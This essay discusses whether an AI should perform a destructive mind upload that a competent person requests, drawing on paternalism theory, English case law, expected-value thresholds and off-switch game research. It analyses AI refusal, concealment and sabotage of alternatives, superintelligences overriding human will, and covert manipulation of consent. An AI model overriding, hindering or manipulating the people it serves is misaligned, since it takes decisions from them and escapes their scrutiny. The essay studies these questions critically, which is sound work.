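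In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg compared a person's authority over their own life to the sovereignty of a state, which has a right to run its own affairs even if its neighbour would run them better. He argued that a competent adult's right to make a voluntary choice that harms no one else similarly takes precedence over their own good. Once Clara had met his strict standard of voluntariness, he would think that no one was entitled to overrule her, even if they were a better judge of her good.

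Kantians reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. As Dworkin explains, they hold that denying adults the right to make their own decisions, even mistaken ones, treats them merely as means to their own good.

Conly would reply that people have this authority only because they are rational, and they are much less rational than Feinberg's view implies. But authority can require a minimum level of ability without increasing as ability rises above it. Every adult gets one vote, for example, regardless of how much they know about politics. Someone could likewise hold that Clara has full authority over her life because she is competent, even though the AI reasons far better than she does. This seems the more plausible view when a person knows what she is giving up and why.

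### Whether declining to help is paternalism

If the AI refuses to upload Clara, it declines to do something for her but doesn't restrain her, so it isn't obvious that it interferes with her liberty. Dworkin raises the same doubt about a wife who hides her own sleeping pills from her potentially suicidal husband. She acts for his good and without his consent, but Dworkin leaves open whether she limits his liberty or autonomy.

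Seana Shiffrin proposed a broader account in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). On her account, someone is paternalist when they substitute their own judgement for another person's, on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide, because they think their own judgement is better. They can do this by omission as well as by action, and they needn't restrict anyone's liberty or even be concerned with the other person's welfare.

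On Shiffrin's account, whether a refusal is paternalist depends on the reason for it. Suppose a man asks to borrow his neighbour's ladder to clear his gutters. She can refuse without insulting him if she needs it herself that afternoon. But refusing because she thinks he is too old to climb ladders would be paternalist, since she would be making a decision about his safety that is his to make.

Groll reaches a similar result by starting from a person's right to decide about their own good. Bob, a patient, can refuse an operation but can't necessarily demand one, since the doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with him. But he can demand that she not refuse solely for his own good. Groll thinks this account fits medicine well, though he prefers a different one that also covers cases where talk of rights seems out of place. In one such case, a company owner bans trans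 fats from the staff cafeteria although every employee objects. Groll thinks the ban would be permissible if she imposed it to cut health-care costs, but not if she did so because she thought her employees were bad at judging what was good for them.

One could fairly object that Clara loses the same thing whatever the AI's reason for refusing. If no one owes her an upload, a bad reason may reflect poorly on the AI without violating her rights, so a refusal could be paternalist without being seriously wrong. But the AI's reason also affects what it would do next. If it refuses because it thinks she values her life too little, it has the same reason to stop her from being uploaded elsewhere.

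In the base case, the AI has few other reasons to refuse, since no one else will be harmed and an upload is presumably little burden to it. But a value-aligned AI might hold that it must never kill anyone, even with their consent. Its refusal would then be a conscientious objection, which Shiffrin distinguishes from paternalism. The AI's developer could still be acting paternalistically if it forbade the AI to upload anyone in order to protect people like Clara from themselves. This would resemble what Dworkin calls "impure paternalism", which is interfering with one group to protect another from its own choices, as when a government stops companies from making cigarettes in order to protect smokers.

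Refusing is also different from hindering and preventing. An AI that only refuses withholds its own work and leaves Clara free to look elsewhere. It would hinder her if, for example, it concealed that a laboratory abroad was developing its own scanner, and it would prevent her if it sabotaged the laboratory. Hindering needs a stronger justification than refusing, preventing needs a stronger one still, and an objection to killing justifies only refusing.

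A possible compromise is that an AI should never help people destroy themselves but also not stop them from doing it on their own. This works for many dangerous requests. A climber, for example, can go up without a rope even if no one helps. But Clara can't scan her own brain, so this rule would leave her no way to be uploaded.

### What patients can refuse and what they can demand

English law distinguishes a patient's refusals from a patient's demands. The Court of Appeal's *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005) concerned Oliver Burke, who had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually leave him unable to swallow. He feared that doctors would stop feeding him by tube because they thought his life was no longer worth living. The court told him he had no reason to fear this. A doctor who deliberately ended a competent patient's life by withdrawing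 tube feeding, when the patient wanted to live, would be guilty of murder. But the doctor's duty to feed Burke came from a general duty to keep patients alive, not from his wish, which only underscored that duty.

The court explained that a competent patient can refuse any treatment, even a blood transfusion without which he will almost certainly die. He can't insist on a treatment in the same way. The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient overall and offers those. The patient can choose any of them or none, even for irrational reasons or no reason. If he asks for a different treatment that the doctor thinks is not clinically indicated, the doctor doesn't have to provide it but should offer to arrange a second opinion.

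This difference is reasonable because a patient who refuses treatment only wants others to leave his body alone, whereas one who demands it wants someone else to act, perhaps against that person's judgement or conscience. On this model, the AI could decline to upload Clara because the procedure would do her no clinical good.

Surgeons sometimes operate on people who get no medical benefit, such as healthy kidney donors, and Clara could say that she too is giving up something for her child. But surgeons would not take the heart of a healthy father to save his daughter, however well he understood that he would die. They would refuse partly for his sake, and partly because people might stop trusting surgeons who killed healthy volunteers, and parents of sick children might come under pressure to volunteer. An AI that uploaded parents on request could create similar pressure. It might therefore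 have a reason, apart from Clara's own good, to refuse such requests as a general policy, even though uploading her alone would harm no one else.

A later case is closer to Clara's because the patient had no one else to ask. JJ, the patient in *JJ v Spectrum Community Health* (Court of Appeal, 2023), was a quadriplegic prisoner who had no teeth and could do no more than push a button with one finger. He wanted to eat boiled sweets, biscuits and crisps, and he accepted the risk of choking. Everyone agreed that he had the mental capacity to make that decision. After a specialist assessed his swallowing, Spectrum, which provided the prison's health care, would give him only soft food. He stopped eating in protest and lived almost entirely on fluids, including nutritional drinks.

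JJ's lawyers argued that the case was about choice, but the appeal court treated it as a case about medical care because someone had to put the food in his mouth. It held that clinicians do not have to provide care they consider clinically inappropriate. The lower court had added that they do not have to find someone else to provide it. Both sides accepted that the refusal interfered with JJ's right to respect for his private life, but the lower court found the interference proportionate, and JJ lost his appeal.

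The court let JJ's only carers deny him something that most people can take for themselves. Some of its reasons apply less clearly to an AI. If JJ had choked to death, his carers would have faced a distressing inquest and possibly prosecution. An AI might face neither, though its developer could. The carers also relied on professional expertise about which foods were safe. But Clara already accepts that the upload will kill her, so the AI would have to rely on its own view of whether her reasons are worth dying for.

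Assisted dying resembles Clara's case in another way, because the patient asks for help to die. Laws that permit it generally let doctors refuse on grounds of conscience, but some places require an objecting doctor to refer the patient. Ontario's medical regulator requires an effective referral to a willing doctor, and the province's highest court upheld this requirement in 2019. Some doctors object to referring patients too, because they think it makes them complicit in a killing. But the requirement at least keeps one doctor's objection from preventing a patient from getting help that the law allows.

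### When there is no one else to ask

The AI can't refer Clara to anyone, because in the base case no one else can reliably carry out a destructive upload. It also can't offer her a useful second opinion, since a copy of the AI would presumably agree with the original.

If the only pharmacist in a remote town refuses to sell contraceptives, people there can't get them at all, whereas the same refusal in a city would only make her customers walk ten minutes to another pharmacy. The AI's refusal to upload people is like the refusal in the town, except that it affects everyone in the world who wants an upload. It has the same effect as a ban, but it hasn't been debated by a legislature and voters can't help to repeal it.

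The AI does not have to upload everyone who asks, but a sole provider needs better reasons to refuse than one provider among many. Even if only one surgeon in the world could transplant hearts, a living father would not be entitled to have her remove his heart for a transplant. A surgeon with a thousand colleagues can decline an operation because she finds it distasteful, and the patient loses very little. If no one else can upload people, the AI's refusal works as a ban, so its reasons should be good enough to justify a law.

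Feinberg would reject a law that stopped Clara for her own good. Conly would weigh the harms and benefits, including the effects on Clara's son. Pressure on other parents might justify a law, but the AI could first try safeguards, such as a waiting period and private interviews to check whether anyone was pressuring Clara. If these worked, pressure would no longer be a reason to refuse her.

The usual reasons for letting providers refuse may also be weaker for an AI. In JJ's case, the Court of Appeal cited guidance against "placing carers in an impossible position in the name of patient autonomy". A carer who watched JJ choke might never get over it. An AI that would not suffer in this way has less of a claim to be excused. Having a conscience or interests of its own would strengthen its claim, but it would still be deciding for everyone.

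The AI could give up some of this power without changing its view. Spectrum took a neutral position in the lower court and promised to follow the judge's decision. The AI could likewise refuse to upload Clara but promise to do so if a court or an elected body ruled that it should. People could then challenge its refusal, but a conscientious objector could not make that promise without giving up the objection.

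The AI could also teach human surgeons to carry out uploads, so that it would no longer be the only provider. This would be risky for Clara, because an inexperienced surgeon might destroy her brain without capturing enough of it to make an emulation. She would then lose her ten years, and her son would have no one. But if the AI kept the method secret to stop her from being uploaded, it would be hindering her as well as refusing to upload her.

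### Whether knowing better gives a right to decide

A different defence of the AI is that it may impose its view because it knows better. In *Freedom or death*, Yudkowsky (1997) considered an argument of this kind on the mailing list of the Extropians, enthusiasts for life extension and other future technologies. The discussion was about freezing or uploading people against their will, the reverse of Clara's case.

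Yudkowsky's rule for humans was "You cannot override the will of others. Death isn't that important." He thought people had to respect each other's opinions, even fatal ones, because anyone who overrides another person might be the one who is mistaken. But he expected superintelligent beings, which he called Powers, to be in charge by the time uploading was possible. He thought humans could never trust their frequent claims to know better, but that the Powers really would be right and so might be entitled to upload people against their will.

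Yudkowsky reasoned that respect for other people's motives is a human protocol that developed as a protection against human nature, and that it suits beings with limited knowledge and conflicting goals. A Power that was never mistaken and could simulate a person's brain in detail might not need it. He said only that the Powers "might" override people, and he admitted that his view rested largely on reasoning he could not yet articulate.

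If this argument justifies uploading people by force, it should also justify refusing to upload them, which is milder. But the argument assumes that a Power cannot be wrong. A real AI could be, and how far to trust its judgement is a separate question. Suppose, though, that Clara's AI is never mistaken.

The AI still has no fact about the upload to teach her, since she agrees that she will die and that this is a real loss. It might know that her ten years are worth more than anything she could leave her son, but that knowledge alone would not entitle it to act against her will. Suppose Bob's doctor knew for certain that he would be better off with the feeding tube. Most people would still think that she must not operate without his consent. If they are right, the risk that the doctor is mistaken is not the only reason she needs his consent.

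Groll distinguishes authority about what is true from authority over a decision. An expert's word gives us a reason to believe something only because it is a guide to the truth, so it gives us no reason to believe a claim we already know is false. By contrast, we can sensibly tell someone with authority over a decision, "I know this will do no good, but it's your decision, so I'll do it." If Clara has this second kind of authority over her life, the AI can't remove it by knowing more than she does.

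A defender of the Powers could reply that we have only ever met fallible doctors, so we may still feel our usual distrust when we imagine one who is certain to be right. Superior knowledge also matters a great deal in Joseph Raz's account of authority, which holds that an authority is legitimate if people would do better, by the reasons that already apply to them, by following it than by relying on their own judgement. A Power could easily meet this condition. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding correctly, and how to end one's life is a plausible example.

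Groll doesn't claim to fully explain why it is wrong to overrule people even when they are about to choose badly. He calls this a hard question and thinks that answering it would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. So the argument for the Powers has not been refuted, but it is incomplete. A being that never made a moral mistake would also know whether Clara's decision was hers to make, and it might conclude that it should respect her choice. We can't assume that it would overrule her just because it would be right about what was good for her.

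The case for uploading Clara is therefore stronger than the case for refusing her, unless the AI has a reason to refuse that does not depend on her good, such as an objection to killing anyone. Ana's claim is weaker because she has authority over what happens to her, but not over whether the emulation will be her. Her opinion on that question is only as good as the arguments for it. But if she accepts the risk that the AI is right, she is making a decision about her own life, and the AI has much the same reason to respect that decision as it has to respect Clara's.

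## How likely death must be, and whose judgement to trust

So far the AI has believed that uploading will kill Ana. But no one should be certain about personal identity, and even a superintelligent AI would presumably assign the claim a probability, called a credence. It might be 60 percent sure that she would die, or 90, or 99.9. How sure it has to be before it should refuse depends on what she could gain and lose.

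### A threshold for uploading

Let p be the AI's credence that Ana survives the upload, U the value to her of life as an emulation, and L the value of the life she has left if she stays as she is. If death counts as zero, uploading has an expected value of pU, and it is better for her than staying when

pU > L, or equivalently p > L/U.

Suppose she has 20 years left, would have 1,000 as an emulation, and values every year equally. Uploading then gives her more expected years if her chance of surviving it is above 20/1,000, or 2 percent. An AI that is 90 percent sure uploading would kill her still thinks she has a 10 percent chance of living 1,000 years. That is an expected 100 years, five times the 20 she would give up. The AI should therefore favour uploading her even though it thinks she will probably die.

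Few people would accept a 90 percent chance of dying today for a 10 percent chance of living 1,000 years, perhaps because the thousandth year adds less to a life than the first. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of years, 20 years are worth ln 20, about 3.0, and 1,000 years are worth ln 1,000, about 6.9. The chance of survival needed to justify uploading then rises to about 43 percent, so an AI that gave Ana a 10 percent chance should refuse.

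The 43 percent threshold depends on using a logarithm and counting in years. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the calculation treats a single year of life as no better than death. If we count in months instead, a single month is no better than death, and the threshold rises to 58 percent. Using a square root instead of a logarithm gives a threshold of 14 percent in either unit. So even if the AI knew exactly how likely Ana was to survive, it might still not know whether uploading was good for her, because that also depends on how much she values distant years.

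The threshold also depends on how long the emulation could run. If it could run for a million years, and every year counted equally, the threshold would fall to 0.002 percent. An AI that was almost certain uploading kills should then upload nearly everyone who asked. This seems a good reason to doubt that every year counts equally. If value instead grows with the logarithm of years lived, the threshold for a million years is still 22 percent.

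U could also be negative. In a LessWrong discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a paper by Nicholas Agar, someone cites the writer Gwern's warning that a sadist could copy an upload and torture the copies. The base case allows only one emulation, but someone could still mistreat it, and it might be unable to escape. If Ana survived as that emulation, uploading could be worse for her than death.

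### Agar's wager

In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Agar (2011) argues that uploading is irrational for almost anyone who will ever have the chance. He calls his argument "Searle's Wager", after the philosopher John Searle, who holds that computers manipulate symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, an upload has no conscious thoughts and the person who uploaded is dead. If Searle is wrong, that person gets a longer and more intelligent life. Someone who refuses to upload lives either way.

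Agar argues that a 20 percent credence in Searle's view, or even less, is enough to make uploading irrational. His wager is about consciousness, but it works the same way for Ana's AI, which doubts that the emulation will be her.

With an 80 percent chance of survival, refusing is better only if U is less than 1.25 times L. For Ana, U is 50 times L if years count equally and 2.3 times L with logarithmic value, so a 20 percent risk of death is far too small to justify refusing. Agar needs to show that people who refuse will have nearly as much to look forward to as people who upload.

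Agar first argues for a larger L. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey predicts that medicine will reach "longevity escape velocity", when new therapies add more than a year to people's life expectancy each year. Agar thinks this is likely to happen before uploading, because uploading requires a complete understanding of the brain. Candidates for uploading could then already expect to live for a thousand years.

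He also argues that U is smaller than it seems. Most of us would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average, because the first million buys most of what we want. Agar thinks modest biological enhancements would likewise satisfy most of our desires. Radical enhancement might be worse, because it could make parents stop caring about their children.

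This is a reasonable argument against becoming a vast machine intelligence, but Ana is asking to go on as she is. Even if someone could live de Grey's thousand years without uploading, the case against it isn't overwhelming. If uploading offered 10,000 years, the logarithmic threshold for the chance of survival would be 75 percent, so someone with an 80 percent chance should still upload.

In *Searle's Wager*, Levy (2011) disputes Agar's stronger claim that the wager requires only some chance that Searle is right. Levy replies that too many actions carry some chance of death for this to guide anyone. The principle would rule out crossing the road, as a post published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) explains. It would also rule out the partial brain implants that Agar accepts, since they too might end consciousness. Levy adds that uploading is probably less likely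 to kill than Agar thinks.

Agar replied in *On the irrationality of mind-uploading* (2012). According to *Is mind-uploading existentially risky? (Part Three)* (2014), a blog post about the exchange, he conceded that the size of the risk matters but argued that it is still large enough to make uploading irrational. He thinks that when well-informed people with no ulterior motive disagree with us, we should take seriously the possibility that they are right. He imagines an omniscient being who offers us a small cash prize if all our main philosophical beliefs are true but will kill us if any are false. Agar wouldn't risk his life on his belief that everything is physical, even though he is fairly sure of it.

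The blog post objects that this bet just restates the wager. The bet also has a small prize, so it leaves out what makes Ana's choice hard. Someone who would refuse to bet their life for $50 might still bet 20 years of life for a good chance of 1,000 years.

In a review quoted in an online discussion of *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Michael Hauskeller accepts that uploading might always be fatal but finds it odd to model the choice on Pascal's wager. Pascal thought that people lose little by believing in God if God does not exist, whereas Ana could lose nearly everything by refusing to upload if she is right about uploading, because she is going to die anyway.

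### Life extension and delay

An AI that can emulate a brain might also be able to slow ageing. If it could give Ana 500 more biological years, the threshold would rise to 50 percent if every year counts equally, and to 90 percent if value grows with the logarithm of years lived. An AI that was 90 percent sure uploading kills should then offer her the treatment instead. It doesn't matter which technology people expect to arrive first, a point the 2014 blog post raises against Agar. Once someone asks to be uploaded, the AI only needs to know what it can offer them now.

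The AI could also suggest waiting for research, which could produce a safer procedure even though it can't directly reveal who the emulation would be. Chalmers is confident that gradual uploading is the safest kind and would be happy to undergo it. If the AI agreed with Weber that slow replacement preserves a person, developing a gradual procedure could greatly raise p.

Ana might die while she waits. Suppose her risk of death is 2 percent a year, every year of life counts equally, and p is 10 percent. Uploading her now gives her 100 expected years. If she waits a year, she has a 98 percent chance of being alive to upload, and she also has the year itself, so waiting reduces her expected years by about one. Waiting is better if p rises by more than about a tenth of a percentage point during the year. Once her yearly risk reaches 10 percent, p has to rise by about one percentage point.

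If she waited ten years and nothing changed, she could expect about 91 years instead of 100. Even if she were certain to get a perfect answer after ten years, waiting would hardly be worthwhile. There is a 90 percent chance she would learn that uploading would kill her, and she would live out her 20 years. There is a 10 percent chance she would learn that she would survive, and allowing for the risk that she dies before getting the answer, she could then expect about 826 years. The weighted average is just over 100 years, about the same as uploading now. If years count equally, the answer adds little because it can only save her from losing 20 years in a gamble that was already good. With logarithmic value, waiting for the answer is better than either uploading now or never uploading.

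An even better plan might be to upload Ana at the end of her natural life. She would have her 20 years and then the same gamble, as long as the AI could scan her before she died or her brain deteriorated. If r is the chance of that, the plan is worth 20 + 100r years, compared with 100 for uploading now, so waiting is better if r is above 80 percent. A superintelligent AI that monitored her health could probably achieve a higher chance than that. It could also preserve her brain if she died suddenly. Chalmers suggests that preserved brains could be uploaded later or reactivated, and he finds it natural to see reactivation as waking from a long coma. An AI that can offer this has little reason to upload a healthy 70-year-old today, whatever it believes about identity, unless she has a special reason to hurry.

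### A requester with six months to live

Eva has an untreatable cancer and expects to die in six months. Like Ana, she thinks she would survive as the emulation. If every year counts equally, her threshold is 0.5/1,000, or 0.05 percent. The simple logarithm fails here because the logarithm of half a year is negative, which would make her last six months worse than death. If we add one year before taking logarithms, the threshold is about 6 percent for Eva and 44 percent for Ana.

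On either calculation, an AI that gives Eva a 10 percent chance of surviving the upload should upload her if the only alternative is death from cancer. Agar makes the same exception, because a terminally ill person may have very little to lose. He considers this situation unlikely because he expects cures to come first, but a real person asking to be uploaded could easily be in Eva's position.

The AI should still ask how much her remaining months matter to her. She might want to see a grandchild born, and could postpone the scan until afterwards if the cancer was unlikely to reach her brain. If it was already spreading there, she might lose memories with each week of delay.

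Refusing Eva would be reasonable if the AI objected to killing whatever the odds, or if it was almost certain that uploading kills. At a 0.1 percent credence that she would survive, Eva should upload if each extra year of life is worth the same, but not if the value of a life grows logarithmically with its length. It seems wrong to base a decision about someone's last months entirely on a one-in-a-thousand chance that a philosophical theory is true. But if Eva understands the odds and still prefers to upload, refusing doesn't seem to protect her from anything.

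### Whose credence to use

The formula uses the AI's credence that Ana will survive, but Ana has her own. Suppose she puts the chance at 95 percent and the AI puts it at 10 percent. With logarithmic value, she should upload if the AI uses her figure and stay if it uses its own.

If the AI used the person's own estimate of how likely uploading is to kill her, it would upload almost everyone who asked, since people who want to be uploaded generally expect to survive. It might as well skip the calculation and follow instructions. But if it used only its own estimate, it would be assuming that it had nothing to learn from her.

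One compromise is to average the two estimates. The AI would have to give Ana's opinion about 39 percent of the weight before the average passed the 43 percent threshold. Her opinion deserves almost no weight on whether the scan will capture her memories, because the AI has the test results and understands them better. It deserves more weight on identity, where the AI has little more evidence than she does. Agar uses his rule about disagreement to make optimists take the risk of death seriously, but the rule also gives a pessimistic AI a reason to take survival seriously.

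However, a careful AI would already have done this. It knows what Ana thinks and what philosophers think, and its 10 percent credence should reflect their disagreement. If it then averaged its credence with hers, it would count her opinion twice. Averaging makes sense only if the AI hasn't yet taken her view into account or has reason to distrust its own reasoning.

Some people doubt that p means anything. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion says that asking how likely you are to really go on rather than be replaced is "a fundamentally confused question". On Parfit's view, too, an AI that knew everything about Ana's psychological continuity with the emulation would have no further fact to be uncertain about. The AI could replace p with the degree to which the emulation would give her what matters in survival. If it accepted Parfit's view completely, that degree would be close to 1.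 If it was only 30 percent sure of Parfit's view, it would still have a probability to put into the formula.

Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, proposes a formula that could in principle be used to calculate this number. He gives every possible future state of mind a weight, which measures how much a person should care about its wellbeing. The weight roughly halves for every extra bit of information that a program would need to produce the future state from the person's present one. He would judge an upload by comparing the expected weight of the person's state shortly afterwards with the weight if they had not uploaded. If the ratio is near 1, uploading is acceptable, and if it is near 0, uploading is equivalent to suicide.

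Leuenberger acknowledges that no one can yet calculate these weights. A superintelligent AI might approximate them, but Ana would still have to accept that similarity between states of mind is what she should care about. Someone who thinks people are animals would reject this whatever the result. Leuenberger's method combines every computable theory and gives simpler ones more weight, but favouring simpler theories is also a philosophical assumption.

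If the question is what would actually be good for Ana, it seems best for the AI to use the most accurate estimate it can get of her chance of survival, and for Ana to say how much she values distant years and how large a risk she is willing to take for them. If that chance is 10 percent, whether uploading is good for her depends on those values.

### What the off-switch game assumes

Computer scientists have modelled when an AI should let a human decide, separating what the human wants from what the human knows. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot designed to do what is best for a human but uncertain what that is. The robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

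Here U stands for the value of the action to the human, and switching off is worth zero. If the robot acts immediately, the expected value is E[U]. If it asks a rational human, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the expected value is E[max(U,0)]. Asking is never worse than deciding alone, because

E[max(U,0)] ≥ max(E[U],0).

For example, suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +4 or −6. Acting immediately is worth −1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which value is correct, asking is worth 2 on average, because she allows the action only when it is good. The robot gains from asking whenever it is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

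The argument requires the human to know whether U is positive. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows where to go and the toddler can't tell whether it is driving badly, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. According to a later paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a robot that is too certain of what an irrational human wants has less reason to let her switch it off, but one that is too uncertain asks so often that it becomes inefficient.

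Ana knows more than a toddler, but she has only part of the knowledge that the game requires. She knows much better than the AI how she feels about risk and living for centuries, but she doesn't know whether she would survive. If the AI were unsure only about those feelings, and she accepted its estimate of a 10 percent chance of survival, it should let her decide. But she thinks the chance is 95 percent, so she would say yes whether or not she would accept a 10 percent chance, and the AI couldn't learn from her answer whether she would. Asking her would therefore be worth E[U], the same as uploading her without asking.

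The AI could learn more by asking about a gamble that doesn't involve identity. Suppose a surgeon offered Ana an operation with a 10 percent chance of giving her 1,000 healthy years and a 90 percent chance of killing her. If she would accept, the upload is worth the risk for her even if the AI's estimate of the odds is right. If she would refuse, she wants the upload only because she thinks it is less likely to kill her than the AI does, and the AI has a reason not to treat her request as proof that uploading is good for her.

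The off-switch game is also about a human's power to stop a machine, whereas Ana wants to make one act. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown command as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the task. Under this approach, if Ana shouted "Stop!" just before the scan, the AI should stop even if it was sure that uploading was good for her. But this doesn't mean the AI must start the scan whenever she says "Go".

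### When obedience is a mistake

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders from a human who knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot learns her preferences from these orders. The paper proves that a robot that acts on its best estimate of her preferences does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, if its model of her is correct. The two robots behave identically only if she never makes a mistake.

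This seems to support an intent-aligned AI that declines Ana's request because it thinks uploading won't give her what she wants. But Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with wrong models of a human's preferences, which depended on ten features of each action. A robot whose model left out some of these features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than it should have, but still did better than one that always obeyed.

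Ana's AI might have left a feature out of its model of human preferences. If the model included staying alive as an organism but not carrying on one's memories and plans, the AI would take her request for a mistake. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot can detect this kind of error by obeying for an initial period, ten orders in their test, while checking how often its model would have led it to follow a first order. Unless it nearly always would have, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

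The AI shouldn't upload people to test its model of what they value. It could collect requests without carrying them out and compare them with its predictions. If the model predicted that thoughtful people would change their minds after hearing every argument, but they kept asking to be uploaded, the AI would have evidence that it had misunderstood what they valued, but this wouldn't show that they would survive.

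### An AI that knows more than the human

In Milli and colleagues' model, the human has information that the robot lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets both sides have private information. In its main example, an AI has some code that would delete files from a human's computer. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Running code that matches the operating system is worth +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0. Code for version 1.0 fails harmlessly on version 2.0, which is worth −1, but code for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0, which is worth −5.

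If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which gives an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. It is therefore best for the AI to act sometimes without the human's permission, even though they want exactly the same thing and she is perfectly rational.

Garber and colleagues prove that if either the human or the AI knows everything the other knows, that one can safely make the decision alone. They also prove that if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, there is an optimal policy in which it always lets her decide. Telling her only part of it is less reliable. In some cases they construct, letting the AI send one extra message changes it from always asking her to hardly ever asking.

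This result applies well to Ben, whose scan would lose his memories of his wife. The AI has private information about its failed mouse trials. If it can show him all of that information and he reasons well, it can let him decide, because he also knows how much those memories matter to him.

It applies less well to Ana, who could have all the AI's evidence and still disagree. The model rules out this kind of disagreement because it assumes that both players start with the same prior probabilities, know that they do, and reason perfectly. So the proof that full communication makes deference safe doesn't show that it is safe to defer to Ana about survival.

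Her request is good evidence that she values a long life and would accept the emulation's way of living. It is very weak evidence that she would survive, because she would have made the same request if her theory of identity were false. It could be stronger evidence of survival if her own attitudes help to make the emulation her, as private conventionalists believe, because the request would then show that she had some of the attitudes her survival required.

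### Comparing the two errors

If the AI wrongly uploads Ana, she loses her remaining 20 years. If it wrongly refuses and never reverses that decision, she loses nearly 1,000 years. The smaller loss is permanent, though, while the AI can correct a wrongful refusal for as long as she lives.

Even so, Ana can lose a lot if the AI refuses. With a 2 percent yearly risk of death, each year of wrongful refusal loses her about 20 of the 1,000 years she could have had, as much as she would lose in a wrongful upload. If the AI thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its refusal is wrong, the expected loss is 2 years for each year it refuses, partly offset by the year she lives in the meantime. The loss is smaller still if the AI promises to scan her or preserve her brain before she dies. An AI that refuses because refusal is reversible should therefore make that promise, since she may otherwise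 die before it can reverse its decision.

People whom the AI wrongly refused to upload would complain, and so would their families, but no one would complain if it wrongly uploaded someone, because the emulation would be pleased. Public pressure would therefore push the AI's developer towards uploading people, even if wrongly uploading them was the worse mistake.

If the AI treats all requesters alike, it will be wrong about all of them or none. A million doctors who each misjudged some patients would make different mistakes and could learn from one another, whereas an AI with a false theory of identity would make the same mistake a million times. After a million wrongful uploads, many participants in any debate about uploading would be emulations that remembered choosing it and were glad they had. Most people who were wrongly refused, however, would still be alive to argue. This gives the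 AI a reason to be more cautious about a general policy of uploading people than about uploading one person.

### If training produced the AI's view

The AI may believe that uploading kills because of how its developer trained it, rather than because the arguments support that view. It might have learned the belief from a large body of human writing in which people fear being copied. Its developer might also have penalised it for helping with anything that resembled killing, and it might then have formed a theory of identity that justified refusing. Training could instead lead the AI to believe wrongly that people survive uploading, as Byrnes's worry about rewarding answers people want to hear suggests. In either case the AI would sincerely report that it had considered the question carefully.

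This possibility should change the AI's credence. Suppose its reasoning gives Ana a 1 percent chance of survival, but it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its training produced this verdict regardless of the truth. If the verdict is worthless, it might fall back on a credence of about one third, roughly in line with the split among philosophers who chose an answer. Its overall credence should then be

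0.2 × 0.33 + 0.8 × 0.01 ≈ 0.07, or about 7 percent.

This is above the 2 percent threshold for someone who values all years equally, so doubt about the AI's training could change its answer. It is far below the logarithmic threshold of 43 percent. Even if the AI were sure that its verdict was worthless, a credence of one third would still be too low. For a requester who values distant years much less, the AI's possible bias is not enough to justify uploading her now.

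A copy of the AI would share the error, but the AI's developer could train other systems on different data, without rewarding any particular answer about identity, and check whether they reached the same conclusion for the same reasons. If their conclusions varied with their training data, the AI should become less confident. Agreement would be some evidence that the AI's view was not an accident of training, although all the systems might have inherited the same human intuitions.

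Milli and colleagues recommend that, until we can rely on a robot's model of what people want, it should err on the side of obedience. That is sensible in their simulations, where a bad order does harm for only one round and the human gives another order in the next. But if Ana's AI obeys her and its belief was right, she will be dead and unable to give another order. An AI that doubts its own training has a good reason to let someone else check its view of identity, but if it uploads a healthy person first, the check will come too late to help her.

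## Warning, persuading and offering: consent when the adviser is superintelligent

However the AI weighs the odds, it will probably warn Ana before acting that it expects uploading to kill her. An instruction-following AI then does as she says. But a superintelligent AI might know her answer before it speaks, and might know how to phrase the warning to change that answer. Her answer could then reflect the AI's choices more than her own.

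### When the wording decides the answer

Suppose the AI can predict how Ana will react to any explanation. It could tell her that she has a 10 percent chance of surviving, or that nine times out of ten she would die. It could begin with Chalmers's gradual replacement of neurons, which favours uploading, or with his twin case, which counts against it. Every version is accurate. If some versions lead her to say yes and others to say no, the AI decides whether the upload goes ahead by picking a version.

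Predicting Ana's answer does not alone take the decision away from her. A woman who knows that her husband will order the fish hasn't ordered it for him, because he would have chosen it whatever she said about the menu. Suppose the AI tries 1,000 clear and accurate explanations on its model of Ana. If it finds that she would say yes after 990 of them, her yes comes from her own convictions. If she would say yes after 520 and no after 480, her answer depends on the wording. So her answer is her own to the extent that she would give it after any fair explanation. The weakness of this test is that someone has to judge which explanations are fair, and the AI may be the only one able to compare them all.

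If the answers are split, the AI should tell Ana that her answer depends on how it explains the choice, and show her a fair explanation that would get a yes beside one that would get a no. This is better than picking a fair explanation at random, which would stop the AI from controlling the outcome but wouldn't give Ana control either. She might reach a firm view after reading both explanations. She might also realise that she doesn't have one, which is a good reason for a healthy person to put off the scan.

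An AI that wants Ana to live has a motive to manipulate her into cancelling the upload. If it succeeded, it would never have to refuse her, and she would go home believing that she had changed her own mind. This would be worse than an open refusal, because she wouldn't know that she had anything to complain about. If the AI openly refused, she could argue with it, complain to its developer or go to court.

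### How persuasive AI already is

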